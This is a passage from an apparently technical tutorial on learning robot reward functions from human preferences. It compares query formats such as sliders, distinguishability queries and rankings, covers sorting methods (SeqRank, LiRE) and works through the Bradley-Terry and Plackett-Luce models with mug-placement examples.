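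An ordinary choice of P shows only that P has the higher return. A slider position between the middle and the end also shows the size of the gap, subject to the person's errors, so it rules out many more possible rewards.

In a simulated driving task with ten features, the slider improved learning whichever way the program chose its queries. After 20 queries chosen by information gain, the alignment between the learned and true weights was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with a three-way choice that included "About Equal". With random queries, the values were 0.75 and 0.64, respectively.

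The results with people were less clear. In two online studies with 18 and 14 participants, a Fetch robot served a drink, and each person answered ten queries per method. Rewards learned from the slider predicted a further set of answers significantly better. Those were also slider answers, which suits a method trained on them, although Wilde and colleagues also report a check with both types. Participants' ratings of the robot's learned behaviour did not differ significantly between the slider and the three-way choice. Participants found the three-way choice slightly but consistently easier, and did not find the slider significantly more expressive.

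People were also much less precise with the slider than the simulated users. The main simulation assumed a typical error of 0.1, but after pilot tests the researchers used 0.35 for real people, which is three to four notches. The slider seems to record useful information about how strong a preference is, but these studies do not show that using it produces a robot people like better.

Annotators can also indicate how strong their preferences are without using a scale. *Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025; workshop version 2024) introduced the distinguishability query, which shows two pairs of clips. The annotator first says which pair is easier to judge, then picks the better clip in that pair only.

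Suppose the pairs are A with B and C with D. The annotator finds the first pair easier, because one arm knocks over a glass and the other does not, and picks A. The program records that A is better than B, and also that the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between C and D in either direction:

R(A) − R(B) > |R(C) − R(D)|

The distinguishability query has four possible answers, the same number as picking the best of four clips. Picking the best clip gives three preference pairs but no information about the size of any gap between clips, while the distinguishability query gives one preference pair and one comparison of gaps. The annotator also does not have to decide whether a tipped mug is worse than an undelivered one, but the program then does not learn which is worse.

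According to Feng and colleagues, the method learned faster than earlier ones on tasks in which robots move or manipulate objects, and people found its questions easier to answer. The gains were most notable in classical control tasks, where the size of a preference matters most. The method assumes that pairs that are easier to compare have a larger difference in value, which may not hold for video. A knocked-over glass is easy to see even if the annotator hardly cares about it, while a dangerously tight grip may be hard to notice. Annotators also have to watch four clips for a single preference pair, so easier questions don't necessarily take less time to answer.

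A ranking can also record the strength of a preference if it allows gaps between items. Ou and colleagues tested one interface with a row of boxes labelled from "Terrible" to "Excellent". People can put several items in one box or leave boxes empty between them. The labels also let an annotator mark all the options as bad, which an ordinary ranking does not. But they bring back the problem that the meaning of a score can drift over a session.

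*ResponseRank* (2025) uses the time people take to answer to estimate how strong their preferences are, without asking an extra question. It assumes that quick answers reflect strong preferences. Because some people are faster than others, it can compare times within groups, such as answers from the same annotator. With robot videos, the time also depends on the length of the clips and on when the decisive event happens, so a quick answer may only mean that the robot fell over in the first second.

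### Writing the instruction

The same clips can produce opposite rankings under different instructions. In another study by Myers and colleagues, 24 people ranked runs of a simulated lunar lander. Each screen showed one of two instructions, either to land softly on the pad or to stay in the air as long as possible. A run where the lander hovers belongs near the top under the second instruction and near the bottom under the first.

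How much the instructions should specify depends on whose preferences the robot should learn. In the banana study, the aim was to learn what each person wanted, so the instructions gave facts instead of a criterion. The top shelf had some space but usually held cooked meals, the middle shelf was for fruit but was already full, and the bottom shelf had plenty of space but held toys. The researchers stressed that there was no correct choice and asked participants to state their shelf preferences before ranking. Wilde and colleagues had participants fill in a similar form about the drink, the path and the speed to encourage consistent answers, and used a two-question quiz to check that they understood the interface. Such a form probably makes answers more consistent, but it may also discourage people from changing their minds when they see something in a video that they had not considered.

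When several annotators teach one shared task, they need a common criterion, which should be something they can see. They can judge "moves without jerking" from a video, but not "uses little motor force". If there are several criteria, the interface can ask about each separately. In the animation study, each screen asked participants to choose the better of two versions on three separate criteria. Separate questions take more clicks but prevent one annotator from judging by speed while another judges by smoothness. The researchers still have to decide how to combine the answers.

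If annotators give only one overall answer, they need to know which criterion comes first. *MAPL* (2026) gives a language model written rules for comparing walking robots, and most of these rules would also suit people. Severe stumbling outweighs everything else. If the robots stumble about equally, the one with smoother actions wins. If the two runs are equally good, the answer is a tie.

Even these rules leave some cases unclear. One requires annotators to strictly prefer the run with fewer or weaker stumbles, while another makes smoothness the main factor when the difference in stumbling is minor. An annotator who sees one light stumble in an otherwise much smoother run could follow either. Preferences are also meant to change gradually, without hard thresholds, but annotators can only choose the first run, the second run or a tie. Testing the instruction on a few difficult pairs before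 the main study would expose problems like these.

Failures need their own rule, because the order in which annotators put them affects what the robot learns. If they always prefer stopping short to tipping the mug over, the policy may learn that the safest thing is not to try. If they always reward getting closer to the shelf, it may learn to rush there and break things. For the mug task, a workable instruction for comparing two clips might read:

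> Choose the clip in which the mug ends up standing on the shelf. If both succeed, choose the one in which the arm disturbs fewer other objects. If they disturb the same number, choose the one with the smoother movement. If both fail, choose the one in which nothing breaks. If something breaks in both or in neither, choose the one that gets the mug closer to the shelf. Press "Tie" if the clips still seem equally good, and "Can't tell" if you cannot see what happens to the mug.

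## Building a ranking from two-at-a-time questions

A program can also build a ranking by asking the annotator to compare two clips at a time. If the annotator prefers clip A to clip B and clip B to clip C, the program can infer that they prefer A to C. Sorting algorithms rely on this property, called transitivity. If it holds, pairwise answers are enough to put any number of clips in order.

Two ratios describe what a method gets from each of the annotator's answers. Feedback efficiency is the number of preference pairs divided by the number of answers. Sample diversity is the number of different clips shown divided by the number of answers. A method that shows two new clips every time has an efficiency of 1 and a diversity of 2. Sorting raises efficiency but lowers diversity, because it has to show some clips more than once.

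### SeqRank: replacing one clip at a time

*Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduces SeqRank, which replaces only one of the two clips after each answer. A hundred answers then require 101 different clips instead of 200, and from the second question on, the annotator has already seen one of the two. SeqRank can pair each new clip with the most recent one (sequential comparison) or with the best one so far (root comparison).

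Hwang and colleagues illustrate both versions with ten clips whose true returns, in order of appearance, are 2, 5, 1, 8, 6, 4, 3, 7, 9 and 10. Each version asks nine questions. In sequential comparison, the program can combine consecutive answers that go in the same direction. The falling run 8, 6, 4, 3 takes three answers and gives six preference pairs, as does the rising run 3, 7, 9, 10. The other three answers give one pair each, for a total of 15. The program can't infer a preference between clips on opposite sides of a change in direction. For example, the clips with returns 5 and 8 both beat the clip between them, so the answers don't show which of the two is better.

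Root comparison gets 26 pairs from the same ten clips. When the clip with return 9 beats the previous best, the program infers that it also beats everything below that clip, so one answer gives eight pairs. The last clip adds nine more. A new clip that loses adds only one. The order in this example is favourable because the best clips come last. Ten clips in random order give about 12 pairs on average with sequential comparison and 14 with root comparison.

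The same reasoning explains the average gain of 100% that the paper reports for root comparison. In a random order, the nth clip is the best so far with probability 1/n, and it then adds n − 1 pairs. Otherwise it adds one. The average is

(1/n) × (n − 1) + (1 − 1/n) × 1 = 2 − 2/n

which approaches two pairs per answer, twice as many as independent questions give. Short sequences fall well below that, with 1.60 pairs per answer after 10 answers and 1.92 after 100.

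For sequential comparison, the paper derives a long-run average of 1/(e − 2), or 1.392 pairs per answer, which is the gain of 39.2%. The derivation splits the sequence at its first change of direction and treats the rest as a fresh random sequence. This slightly underestimates the gain. A falling run that begins at a peak starts from an unusually good clip, so it has more room to keep falling. The chance that L clips in random order all rise or all fall is 2/L!, and adding this up over all lengths gives

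2 × (1/2! + 1/3! + 1/4! + …) = 2(e − 2) ≈ 1.437

For four clips, the average over all 24 possible orders is 3.75 pairs, while the paper's formula gives 3.72. The difference is too small to affect the choice between the two versions.

Implied pairs are not independent, so Hwang and colleagues' bound on the reward model's error includes the term √((Δ + 1)/S). Here S is the number of pairs, and Δ is the largest number of other pairs that any one pair depends on. Adding implied pairs increases both S and Δ. As training continues, the bound shrinks at the same rate for root comparison as for independent pairs, and slightly more slowly for sequential comparison.

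### Tests of SeqRank

In simulation, a program answered the questions by comparing true returns, so its answers were always transitive. On five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which simulated bodies have to walk, run or hop, root comparison raised the average reward by 29.0% compared with independent pairs, and sequential comparison raised it by 10.3%. Almost two thirds of root comparison's gain came from one task, making a four-legged robot walk, where the reward rose from 354 to 729. On six simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, average success was 65.7% with independent pairs, 66.5% with sequential comparison and 82.1% with root comparison.

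Hwang and colleagues also had 35 people teach a simulated cheetah to run as fast as possible. Five of them trained it from scratch with 200 answers. Their policies earned 47.7% more reward with root comparison, and 38.6% more with sequential comparison, than with independent pairs. The other 30 each gave 20 answers to fine-tune models already trained on simulated answers. On a five-point scale of satisfaction, where a higher score also meant less stress, participants gave independent pairs 2.20, sequential comparison 3.00 and root comparison 3.93. They found it convenient to compare each new clip with their current favourite.

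The satisfaction scores are better evidence than the rewards, which for training from scratch come from five people. The task also suited the method. Hwang and colleagues report that participants judged mainly by how far the cheetah moved. Someone who judges by a single visible quantity will rarely contradict themselves, so transitivity was likely to hold.

The final test used a real UR-5 robot arm, which had to place a block at a target by moving a fixed distance in one of eight directions at each step. The policy trained for 20,000 steps in simulation and then for 3,000 on the real arm, with a new reward model and 800 answers per method. The policy succeeded in 34.4% of attempts with independent pairs, 41.0% with sequential comparison and 50.5% with root comparison. The reward model's accuracy rose in the same order, from 75.8% to 80.9% to 84.9%.

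### LiRE: finding each clip's place

Root comparison is good at finding the best clip but leaves most of the others unordered. A clip that loses to the current best could be nearly as good or a complete failure. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) builds a complete ranking instead. Its method, LiRE, learns from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour.

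1. The program starts a list with one random clip.
2. It draws a new clip and asks the annotator to compare it with a clip from the middle of the list.
3. If the new clip is better, the program continues in the upper half. If it is worse, the program continues in the lower half. If the two tie, the new clip joins the other clip's group and the search ends.
4. The program asks about the middle of the remaining part, and so on until the new clip has a place.
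5. It draws the next clip and repeats the search until it has used up the answers allowed for the list.

Every pair of clips in the list then becomes a preference, or a tie if both clips are in the same group. Placing clips this way is called binary insertion. Ties make it faster because they end a search early and keep the number of groups small. Choi and colleagues report that the lists in their main tests had about nine groups on average, and that placing a clip took only about two comparisons.

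The groups depend on the doubtful assumption that two clips which each tie with a third also tie with each other. In the simulations, the program that supplied the answers declared a tie whenever the returns of two clips differed by less than 12.5. If three clips have returns of 100, 110 and 120, the middle one ties with both of the others, but those two differ by 20 and do not tie. If the program compares each of those two only with the middle clip, all three end up in one group, and the list contains a false tie even though every answer was correct.

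Large groups of tied videos also make the list less useful. When Choi and colleagues doubled the threshold for a tie to 25, LiRE did about as well as comparing independent pairs on a task where a robot arm presses a button from above. An annotator who chooses "Tie" whenever a comparison takes some thought could have the same effect.

### Eight clips and 17 questions

Sorting eight clips shows what the method gains and what it gives up. The second clip needs one question, the third and fourth need at most two each, and the fifth to eighth need at most three each:

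1 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 17

The finished list implies 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 preference pairs. The table compares this with other ways to use 17 questions, assuming no ties. The pair counts for SeqRank are averages over random orders.

| Method | Different clips | Preference pairs | Feedback efficiency | Sample diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs | up to 34 | 17 | 1.0 | up to 2.0 |
| SeqRank, sequential | 18 | about 24 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
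| SeqRank, root | 18 | about 29 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Binary insertion | 8 | 28 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

The 28 pairs all come from the same eight clips. If the robot never drops the mug in any of them, the reward model learns nothing about dropped mugs. Asking the 17 questions about separate pairs would cover 34 clips, which are more likely to include a drop. The implied pairs also add no new judgements, because 17 answers to two-way questions convey at most 17 bits, whether the program turns them into 17 labels or 28.

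If pairs are independent and each clip appears only once, we can't tell whether the winner of one pair is better or worse than the loser of another. A ranked list puts all its clips on one scale. It also gives some information about the strength of preferences, which is Choi and colleagues' main argument for it. If C beats B and B beats A, the gap between C and A must be larger than the gap between C and B.

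Binary insertion has an advantage over root comparison when there are many clips to sort. Sorting 64 clips takes at most 321 questions and gives 2,016 pairs, more than six per answer, while root comparison would give about 630 pairs from the same number of questions. With only eight clips to sort, root comparison looks like the better choice, because the same number of questions would give about as many pairs and cover more than twice as many clips.

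### Several short lists or one long one

Each new clip takes more answers to place as a list grows, so the same number of answers places fewer clips. Choi and colleagues therefore stop each list after 100 answers and start another. With 500 answers, they build five lists containing about 237 different clips in total. The measured efficiency is 11.3 pairs per answer, counting ties, and the diversity is 0.47.

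They tested this choice on two Meta-World tasks by dividing 500 answers in different ways.

| How the 500 answers are divided | Success, pressing a button | Success, pulling a lever |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs | 36.9% | 70.2% |
| 50 lists of 10 answers | 53.6% | 70.5% |
| 25 lists of 20 answers | 65.1% | 92.7% |
| 10 lists of 50 answers | 71.3% | 93.4% |
| 5 lists of 100 answers | 67.2% | 95.7% |
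| 1 list of 500 answers | 77.7% | 99.3% |

One long list did best on both tasks, so the extra variety of clips did not make up for the lost pairs. The results for the button task vary too much between training runs to compare the longer lists with confidence. Short lists still have a practical advantage, because several annotators can each build one at the same time. They cannot easily share the work on a single list, since each question depends on the previous answer.

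### LiRE's results in simulation

Choi and colleagues made their own benchmark because a policy trained on some popular robot datasets can do well even when the rewards are wrong. On their box-closing task, a policy succeeded 93.4% of the time with the true reward and less than 1% with random rewards. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later used the same Meta-World data, but with random pairs instead of lists.

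With 500 simulated answers, LiRE averaged 74.8% success across eight Meta-World tasks, compared with 61.8% for SeqRank and 53.7% for independent pairs. LiRE's advantage varied by task, however. On a task with a button behind a wall, LiRE succeeded 79.1% of the time and independent pairs 8.3%, but on a sweeping task LiRE was no better. With 1,000 answers, LiRE averaged 82.9% and SeqRank 67.5%. The comparison included only the sequential version of SeqRank, which had been the weaker of the two in Hwang and colleagues' own tests.

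LiRE also replaces the usual exponential formula for turning returns into preference probabilities with a linear one. All the figures in the previous paragraph use the linear formula. The next table separates the formula's effect from that of the list, using Choi and colleagues' results averaged over the same eight tasks. A training pass is one run through the preference pairs.

| Formula and length of training | Independent pairs | Ranked lists |
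|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 300 passes | 40.4% | 45.9% |
| Exponential, 5,000 passes | 56.7% | 74.6% |
| Linear, 300 passes | 53.7% | 74.8% |

Lists helped in every row, but with the usual formula most of the benefit appeared only after much longer training. LiRE's lead over SeqRank is less secure, because it depends partly on the choice of formula, which is unrelated to how the annotator answers. Choi and colleagues tested both methods with both formulas on four tasks. With the linear formula, LiRE averages 73.4% and SeqRank 58.9%, but with the exponential formula, SeqRank leads by 51.5% to 39.8%.

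On the DeepMind Control Suite, again with 500 answers and the linear formula, LiRE had the highest average return of the three methods on all three tasks.

| Task | Independent pairs | SeqRank | LiRE | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopping | 54 | 81 | 99 | 158 |
| Two-legged walking | 677 | 699 | 822 | 840 |
| Humanoid walking | 84 | 81 | 104 | 251 |

The only human annotator was one of the researchers, who gave 200 answers per method on a new version of the button task. With the linear formula, success was 43.3% for independent pairs, 74.1% for SeqRank and 90.7% for LiRE. With the exponential formula, the rates were 38.0%, 40.9% and 78.3% in the same order. The differences are large, but they come from one task and one person who knew what each method was supposed to do.

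### How a wrong answer spreads

One wrong answer while building a sorted list can produce several wrong labels, as it can when picking the best of several clips. Suppose a list contains seven clips and the new clip is better than all of them. The program first compares it with the fourth, and the annotator picks the fourth by mistake. The program then searches only the bottom three. The new clip correctly beats the sixth and then the fifth, so the program places it just below the fourth, under four worse clips.

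Four clips that should be below it are now above it. Of the 28 pairs that the list implies, four are in the wrong order, and the annotator never compared three of those. One wrong answer in 17 has made 14% of the labels wrong, compared with 6% if the annotator had labelled 17 independent pairs.

Mistakes usually change the ranking less than this, because people are most likely to confuse clips of similar quality. If the new clip had belonged just above the fourth, the same wrong answer would have moved it by one place and reversed one pair.

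*Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning* (Maystre and Grossglauser, 2015) limits how far wrong answers can distort a ranking made with Quicksort, another sorting method. Quicksort picks a random item, compares all the others with it, and then sorts the better and worse items separately in the same way. Each wrong answer has a distance, which is the number of places that separate the two items in the true order. The total displacement of all items in the final ranking is at most twice the sum of these distances. The proof does not cover binary insertion, but the example with eight clips happens to match the limit exactly. The annotator confused the best clip with the fifth best, a distance of four. The best clip fell four places and four others each rose one, for a total displacement of eight.

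*How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* (2026) considers a harsher case, in which every answer is equally likely to be wrong, however different the two items are. If errors are rare, Quicksort on a long list produces about twice as many reversed pairs as asking about every pair directly. For eight clips, the paper's formula gives about 1.4 times as many. Quicksort needs about 17 questions on average for eight clips, compared with 28 for asking about every pair, but each wrong answer reverses about 2.3 pairs on average.

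LiRE nevertheless held up well when Choi and colleagues randomly reversed up to 30% of the preferences on the button and lever tasks. Its success fell less than that of independent pairs, and on the lever task LiRE with 30% errors beat independent pairs with none. This is consistent with the example, where a single mistake leaves the list with 24 correct pairs out of 28, compared with 16 out of 17 for independent pairs, so the list has a larger share of wrong labels but also more correct ones. Random mistakes also push some clips up and others down, so they probably partly cancel out when the program fits a reward model to many clips.

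Human mistakes may not cancel out. An annotator who never notices that the gripper is squeezing too hard will place every such clip too high in the list, and each of those answers will then produce several consistent but wrong pairs. Tests with random errors on two tasks cannot show how well LiRE would work with such mistakes.

One way to limit the damage from wrong answers is to use sorting only to choose the questions. Maystre and Grossglauser sort the items repeatedly, discard the resulting rankings and fit a Bradley-Terry model to the actual answers. A wrong answer then adds only one wrong label, and a later sort may ask about the same two items again. They tested this on 6,120 animated images, with simulated answers from a model fitted to more than 100,000 human judgements about which image better expressed happiness. Mergesort needed about half as many comparisons as random pairs to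 reach the same accuracy. SeqRank and LiRE instead train on the implied pairs as if the annotator had compared them directly.

Sorting can also go wrong when every answer is sincere. Preferences can form a loop, which no single reward can fit, when someone judges different pairs by different features or, as *REBEL* (2024) notes, when different people answer. Loops can also occur when pairs are chosen independently, but sorting hides them. Once A has beaten B and B has beaten C, the program infers that A beats C and never asks about that pair. It could detect a loop only by also asking about some pairs whose order it had already inferred.

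## Turning answers into a reward function

A reward model is usually a neural network that takes one step of the robot's behaviour and outputs a number. The only evidence about the right number is a list of answers such as "A is better than B", so the program needs a formula for how likely each answer would be if the network's numbers were correct. Training then adjusts the network to make the answers people gave as likely as possible.

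Suppose the reward model currently gives the four mug clips returns of 2 for clip A (a clean placement), 1 for clip B (the mug placed but a glass knocked over), 0 for clip C (the mug tipped over) and −1 for clip D (the mug never delivered). The annotator ranks them in the same order.

### The Bradley-Terry model

How often an annotator prefers A to B depends on the random errors added to the two hidden values. If each error comes independently from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, then the difference between two errors follows a logistic curve, and the probability is

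P(A ≻ B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability depends only on the gap between the returns. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.731, a gap of 2 gives 0.881 and a gap of 3 gives 0.953. Each extra unit of return multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72.

Each return is a sum of step rewards. If each clip has four steps, the network might assign rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 to A, and 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5 to B, where the glass tips over in the third step.

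The program measures how badly the network predicts an answer with the cross-entropy loss:

L = −[y × ln P(A ≻ B) + (1 − y) × ln P(B ≻ A)]

Here y is 1 if the annotator chose A and 0 if the annotator chose B. The loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313 for choosing A and 1.313 for choosing B. The program adds up the losses for all the answers and changes the network to reduce the total.

After the annotator chooses A, training raises the reward of every step in A and lowers the reward of every step in B, each with a strength of 1 − 0.731 = 0.269. If the network had already given A a probability of 0.99, the strength would be only 0.01. Three of B's steps look like steps in A, so the increases and decreases on them mostly cancel. Most of the change therefore affects B's third step, where the glass falls, even though the label doesn't identify that step. Real clips differ in many ways, so it takes many comparisons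 to separate the causes of the annotators' preferences.

### Ties

Christiano and colleagues treat a tie as half a vote for each clip by setting y to 0.5. For C and D, whose returns differ by 1, the loss is then (0.313 + 1.313) / 2 = 0.813. The loss is lowest, at 0.693, when the two returns are equal, so training moves the returns closer together.

Half a vote each is a workaround, because the Bradley-Terry model has no third outcome. Davidson's model from 1970, which *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) describes, gives ties a probability of their own, proportional to the geometric mean of the two clips' strengths. If the strength of a clip is w = exp(R), then

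P(tie) = ν√(w_C × w_D) / (w_C + w_D + ν√(w_C × w_D))

where ν describes how readily the annotator declares a tie. With ν = 1, the annotator calls C and D equal 31% of the time, but A and D only 18% of the time. Fitting ν to the data lets the program distinguish a cautious annotator from clips that really are alike.

### What the answers leave open

If both clips have T steps, comparing them cannot reveal a constant c added to every step's reward, because it cancels out:

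(R(A) + cT) − (R(B) + cT) = R(A) − R(B)

A constant added to the reward at every step does not cancel when the clips have different lengths. If A has 30 steps and B has 20, adding 0.1 per step widens A's lead in total reward from 1 to 2 and raises the probability of choosing A from 0.731 to 0.881.

How often the annotator makes errors sets the scale of the rewards. A gap of 1 means that the annotator would choose the better clip 73% of the time, so an annotator who makes fewer errors produces larger gaps for the same clips. If the annotator never makes an error, the gaps can keep growing, because widening them always lowers the loss. For example, widening the gap between A and B from 1 to 2 cuts the loss from 0.313 to 0.127. Contradictory answers normally stop this growth. If there are too few of them, the program has to stop it, for example by penalising large network weights or ending training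 early.

### Ranking as repeated choice

The Plackett-Luce model extends pairwise comparison to rankings of more than two clips. If the errors are independent and Gumbel-distributed, the probability that clip A has the highest noisy value among four clips is A's strength divided by the total strength of all four. The model then removes A and applies the same rule to the remaining clips.

| Choice | Clips left | Calculation | Probability |
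|---|---|---|---|
| A first | A, B, C, D | 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1 + 0.37) | 0.644 |
| B second | B, C, D | 2.72 / (2.72 + 1 + 0.37) | 0.665 |
| C third | C, D | 1 / (1 + 0.37) | 0.731 |

D comes last with probability 1. The probability of the whole ranking is 0.644 × 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.313, and its loss is −ln 0.313 = 1.16. With these returns, this is the most likely of the 24 possible orders, but an annotator would give it less than a third of the time.

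For K clips in the order 1, 2, …, K, the formula is

P(1 ≻ 2 ≻ … ≻ K) = ∏ₖ exp(R(k)) / (exp(R(k)) + exp(R(k+1)) + … + exp(R(K)))

where the product runs over k = 1 to K. With K = 2, the second factor is exp(R(2)) / exp(R(2)) = 1. Only the first factor remains, and it is the Bradley-Terry probability.

An annotator who forms one noisy impression of each clip and then sorts the clips by those impressions, working in any order, produces the same ranking probabilities as one who chooses clips from best to worst. This holds if the errors in the impressions are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution.

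If the annotator puts C and D joint third, the program can stop after the second choice and use 0.644 × 0.665 = 0.428, the combined probability of the two rankings that begin with A and B. Stopping there treats the order of C and D as missing, so it doesn't move their returns closer together as a tie label would.

### Breaking the ranking into pairs

Rank breaking splits a ranking into all the preference pairs it implies and fits them with the Bradley-Terry loss. The ranking of the mug clips gives six pairs.

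| Pairs | Gap in return | Probability | Loss per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, C over D | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| A over C, B over D | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| A over D | 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 |

The six losses add up to 1.24, which corresponds to a 0.289 probability of getting these six answers from six separate queries. The Plackett-Luce loss is lower, at 1.16, but it is for a different event, so the lower number doesn't mean a better fit.

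Splitting a ranking into pairs does not distort the individual comparisons. Under Plackett-Luce, clip A ranks above clip C with probability 0.881 whichever other clips are shown, as in a direct comparison. With enough rankings, fitting the pairs therefore gives the same returns as fitting the full formula.

Breaking a ranking into pairs loses the connection between them. A ranking of four clips cannot contain a loop, so it conveys at most log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits, while six separate answers can convey up to 6 bits. With these returns, six separate answers would contain a loop about 28% of the time. The pairs in a ranking also share errors, because misjudging one clip affects all three pairs that include it.

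The designer also has to choose how much weight to give a ranking. Adding up the six losses gives one ranking the weight of six pairwise answers, while averaging them gives it the weight of one. The choice matters when a dataset mixes rankings with single comparisons, but not when every query has four clips.

### How many comparisons a ranking is worth

Fisher information measures how precisely an unknown number can be estimated from an answer. Doubling the information halves the variance of the estimate. Suppose the four returns are known to be in the proportions 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the program only has to estimate their overall scale. The next table gives the information in each kind of answer as a multiple of the information in an average pairwise comparison of these clips.

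| Answer | Preference pairs | Worth in separate comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four | 3 | 2.0 |
| Full ranking, broken into pairs | 6 | 4.1 |
| Full ranking, fitted with Plackett-Luce | 6 | 4.5 |
| Six separate comparisons | 6 | 6.0 |

A full ranking of four videos gives much more information than one comparison but clearly less than six independent ones. Breaking it into six pairs loses about a tenth of that information. A larger problem is that a program that treats the pairs as independent underestimates its uncertainty, making its error bars about 18% too narrow. This matters if it uses that uncertainty to choose the next query or decide when to stop. The exact figures depend on the returns and on what the program is trying to learn, and they assume that annotators follow the Plackett-Luce model.

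### Theory on longer rankings

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared the two ways of fitting a ranking in general. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, that annotators follow Plackett-Luce exactly, and that the queries come from a fixed dataset. They also assume that K is small, citing advice to ask people to compare no more than seven options. Both methods then find the true weights as the number of rankings, n, grows. With probability 1 − δ, the error for broken pairs is at most proportional to

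√((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

With very large n, the full Plackett-Luce fit has the lower variance, as in the mug example, but for finite n its guarantee is worse because it contains an extra factor of K⁴ under the square root. Zhu and colleagues think this factor comes from a loose proof rather than a real disadvantage. Their main results concern single choices, such as answers from a chatbot. For robots, they extend the pairwise analysis to trajectories that start in the same state, summing the rewards along each one.

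The same factor appears in *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024), where the program chooses which K items to show. The paper also assumes a linear reward and Plackett-Luce answers. For a fixed number of rankings, its upper bound on the squared error grows with K⁴, so going from two items to four makes the bound 16 times larger. Yet in the paper's experiments on artificial and language data, larger K reduced the number of answers needed. An upper bound only limits how large the error can be, so its growth with K is not evidence that longer rankings are worse.

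Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) try to close this gap between theory and experiment in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*. They study online learning, in which the program collects feedback as it goes, and note that earlier guarantees did not improve with longer feedback and could get worse. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) summarise the work in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, reporting a proof that longer rankings can improve sample efficiency, so the program needs fewer queries. The result assumes that annotators follow Plackett-Luce and that the program picks suitably informative items, so it does not cover long rankings of badly chosen clips.

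Lee and colleagues also found that rank breaking was faster to compute and worked better in practice than the full Plackett-Luce fit on the same rankings. This is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' result about variance, which applies to very large datasets that obey the model. Rank breaking also depends on weaker assumptions, because it requires correct probabilities only for pairs, while the full fit requires them for complete orders. If annotators depart from Plackett-Luce, that difference could easily outweigh losing a tenth of the information. Katkuri and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two loss functions when a vision-language model supplied the rankings.

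### Full rankings against best picks

The theoretical case for ranking is stronger when the alternative is picking only the best clip. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) examines how many answers a program needs to put a fixed set of items in the right order, ignoring mistakes between items whose values differ by less than ε. The annotator sees every item each time. The annotator's errors are independent and share one distribution, which can be any from a broad family that includes the normal, logistic and Gumbel distributions. The program is given only an upper limit V on the errors' variance.

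Up to logarithmic factors, the number of answers needed in the worst case grows in proportion to

- V / ε² with full rankings
- V / (P_min × ε²) with best picks

P_min is the probability that an annotator picks the least popular item as the best. With best picks, the program learns how two items compare only when an annotator picks one of them, so it learns about two bad items only when an annotator picks one by mistake. In the mug example, annotators pick D only 3.2% of the time, and dividing by 0.032 makes the second expression 31 times as large as the first.

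This differs from the earlier table, where a best pick is worth almost half as much as a full ranking, because the table assumes that one unknown number determines all four returns. A win for A therefore also provides information about D. Alovisetti and colleagues' program treats the items as unrelated and must place each one separately. A reward model falls in between, because it can apply what it learns from one clip of a dropped mug to others.

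It also matters whether the bad clips need to be in the right order. Alovisetti and colleagues note that an earlier analysis reached a lower number for best picks by tolerating mistakes among items that rarely win. That may be acceptable for choosing the best of several finished policies, but early in training almost every clip is a failure, and the robot improves by learning which failures are less bad.

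Partial rankings, in which annotators rank only the top m items they see, fall between these extremes. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) analyses the search for a nearly best item and shows that a program can learn up to m times as fast from these rankings as from best picks. The gain can be smaller, as in the mug example, where a full ranking of four is worth 2.2 best picks.

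*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) compared learning from a full ranking of the options with learning from the top choice alone, using simulated driving and lunar landing. Each run had 25 queries, with either three or five options per query. Learning from the full ranking was significantly better. Ranking three options worked as well as picking the best of five, so the annotator could watch two fewer clips per query.

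### Near-certain preferences

Comparing good clips only with obvious failures is a poor way to find out which good clip is better. Suppose annotators prefer success P to failure F 99% of the time, and success Q to the same failure 98% of the time. Nobody compares P with Q directly. The Bradley-Terry model works out that comparison by multiplying odds:

odds(P ≻ Q) = odds(P ≻ F) × odds(F ≻ Q)

This gives odds of 99 × (1/49), or a 67% chance that P beats Q. Suppose two training runs miss the 99% figure by about one percentage point, with one learning 99.99% and the other 98.01%. The first then gives P a 99.5% chance of beating Q, and the second gives it a 50% chance. Both runs fit the collected answers almost equally well, but only the first predicts a clear preference between the two successes.

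The percentages come from *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024). The paper gives the first result as 96%, but its formula gives 99.5%. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this sensitivity affects any pairwise model in which the probability is a smooth, symmetric and increasing function of the difference in value, with limits of 0 and 1. To test this, they also trained a language model on artificial preferences between dogs, cats and birds. Small changes in the training data moved some of its learned preferences from near 0 to near 1, though not always where the theory predicted.

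Xu and Kankanhalli also prove that Plackett-Luce with three or more items is less sensitive than Bradley-Terry, in that large swings occur over a smaller range of probabilities. For example, one probability changes more than twice as fast as another over 7.4% of the possible values under Bradley-Terry, but over less than 4.2% under Plackett-Luce. They conclude that longer rankings may make a model more robust but cost more to collect.

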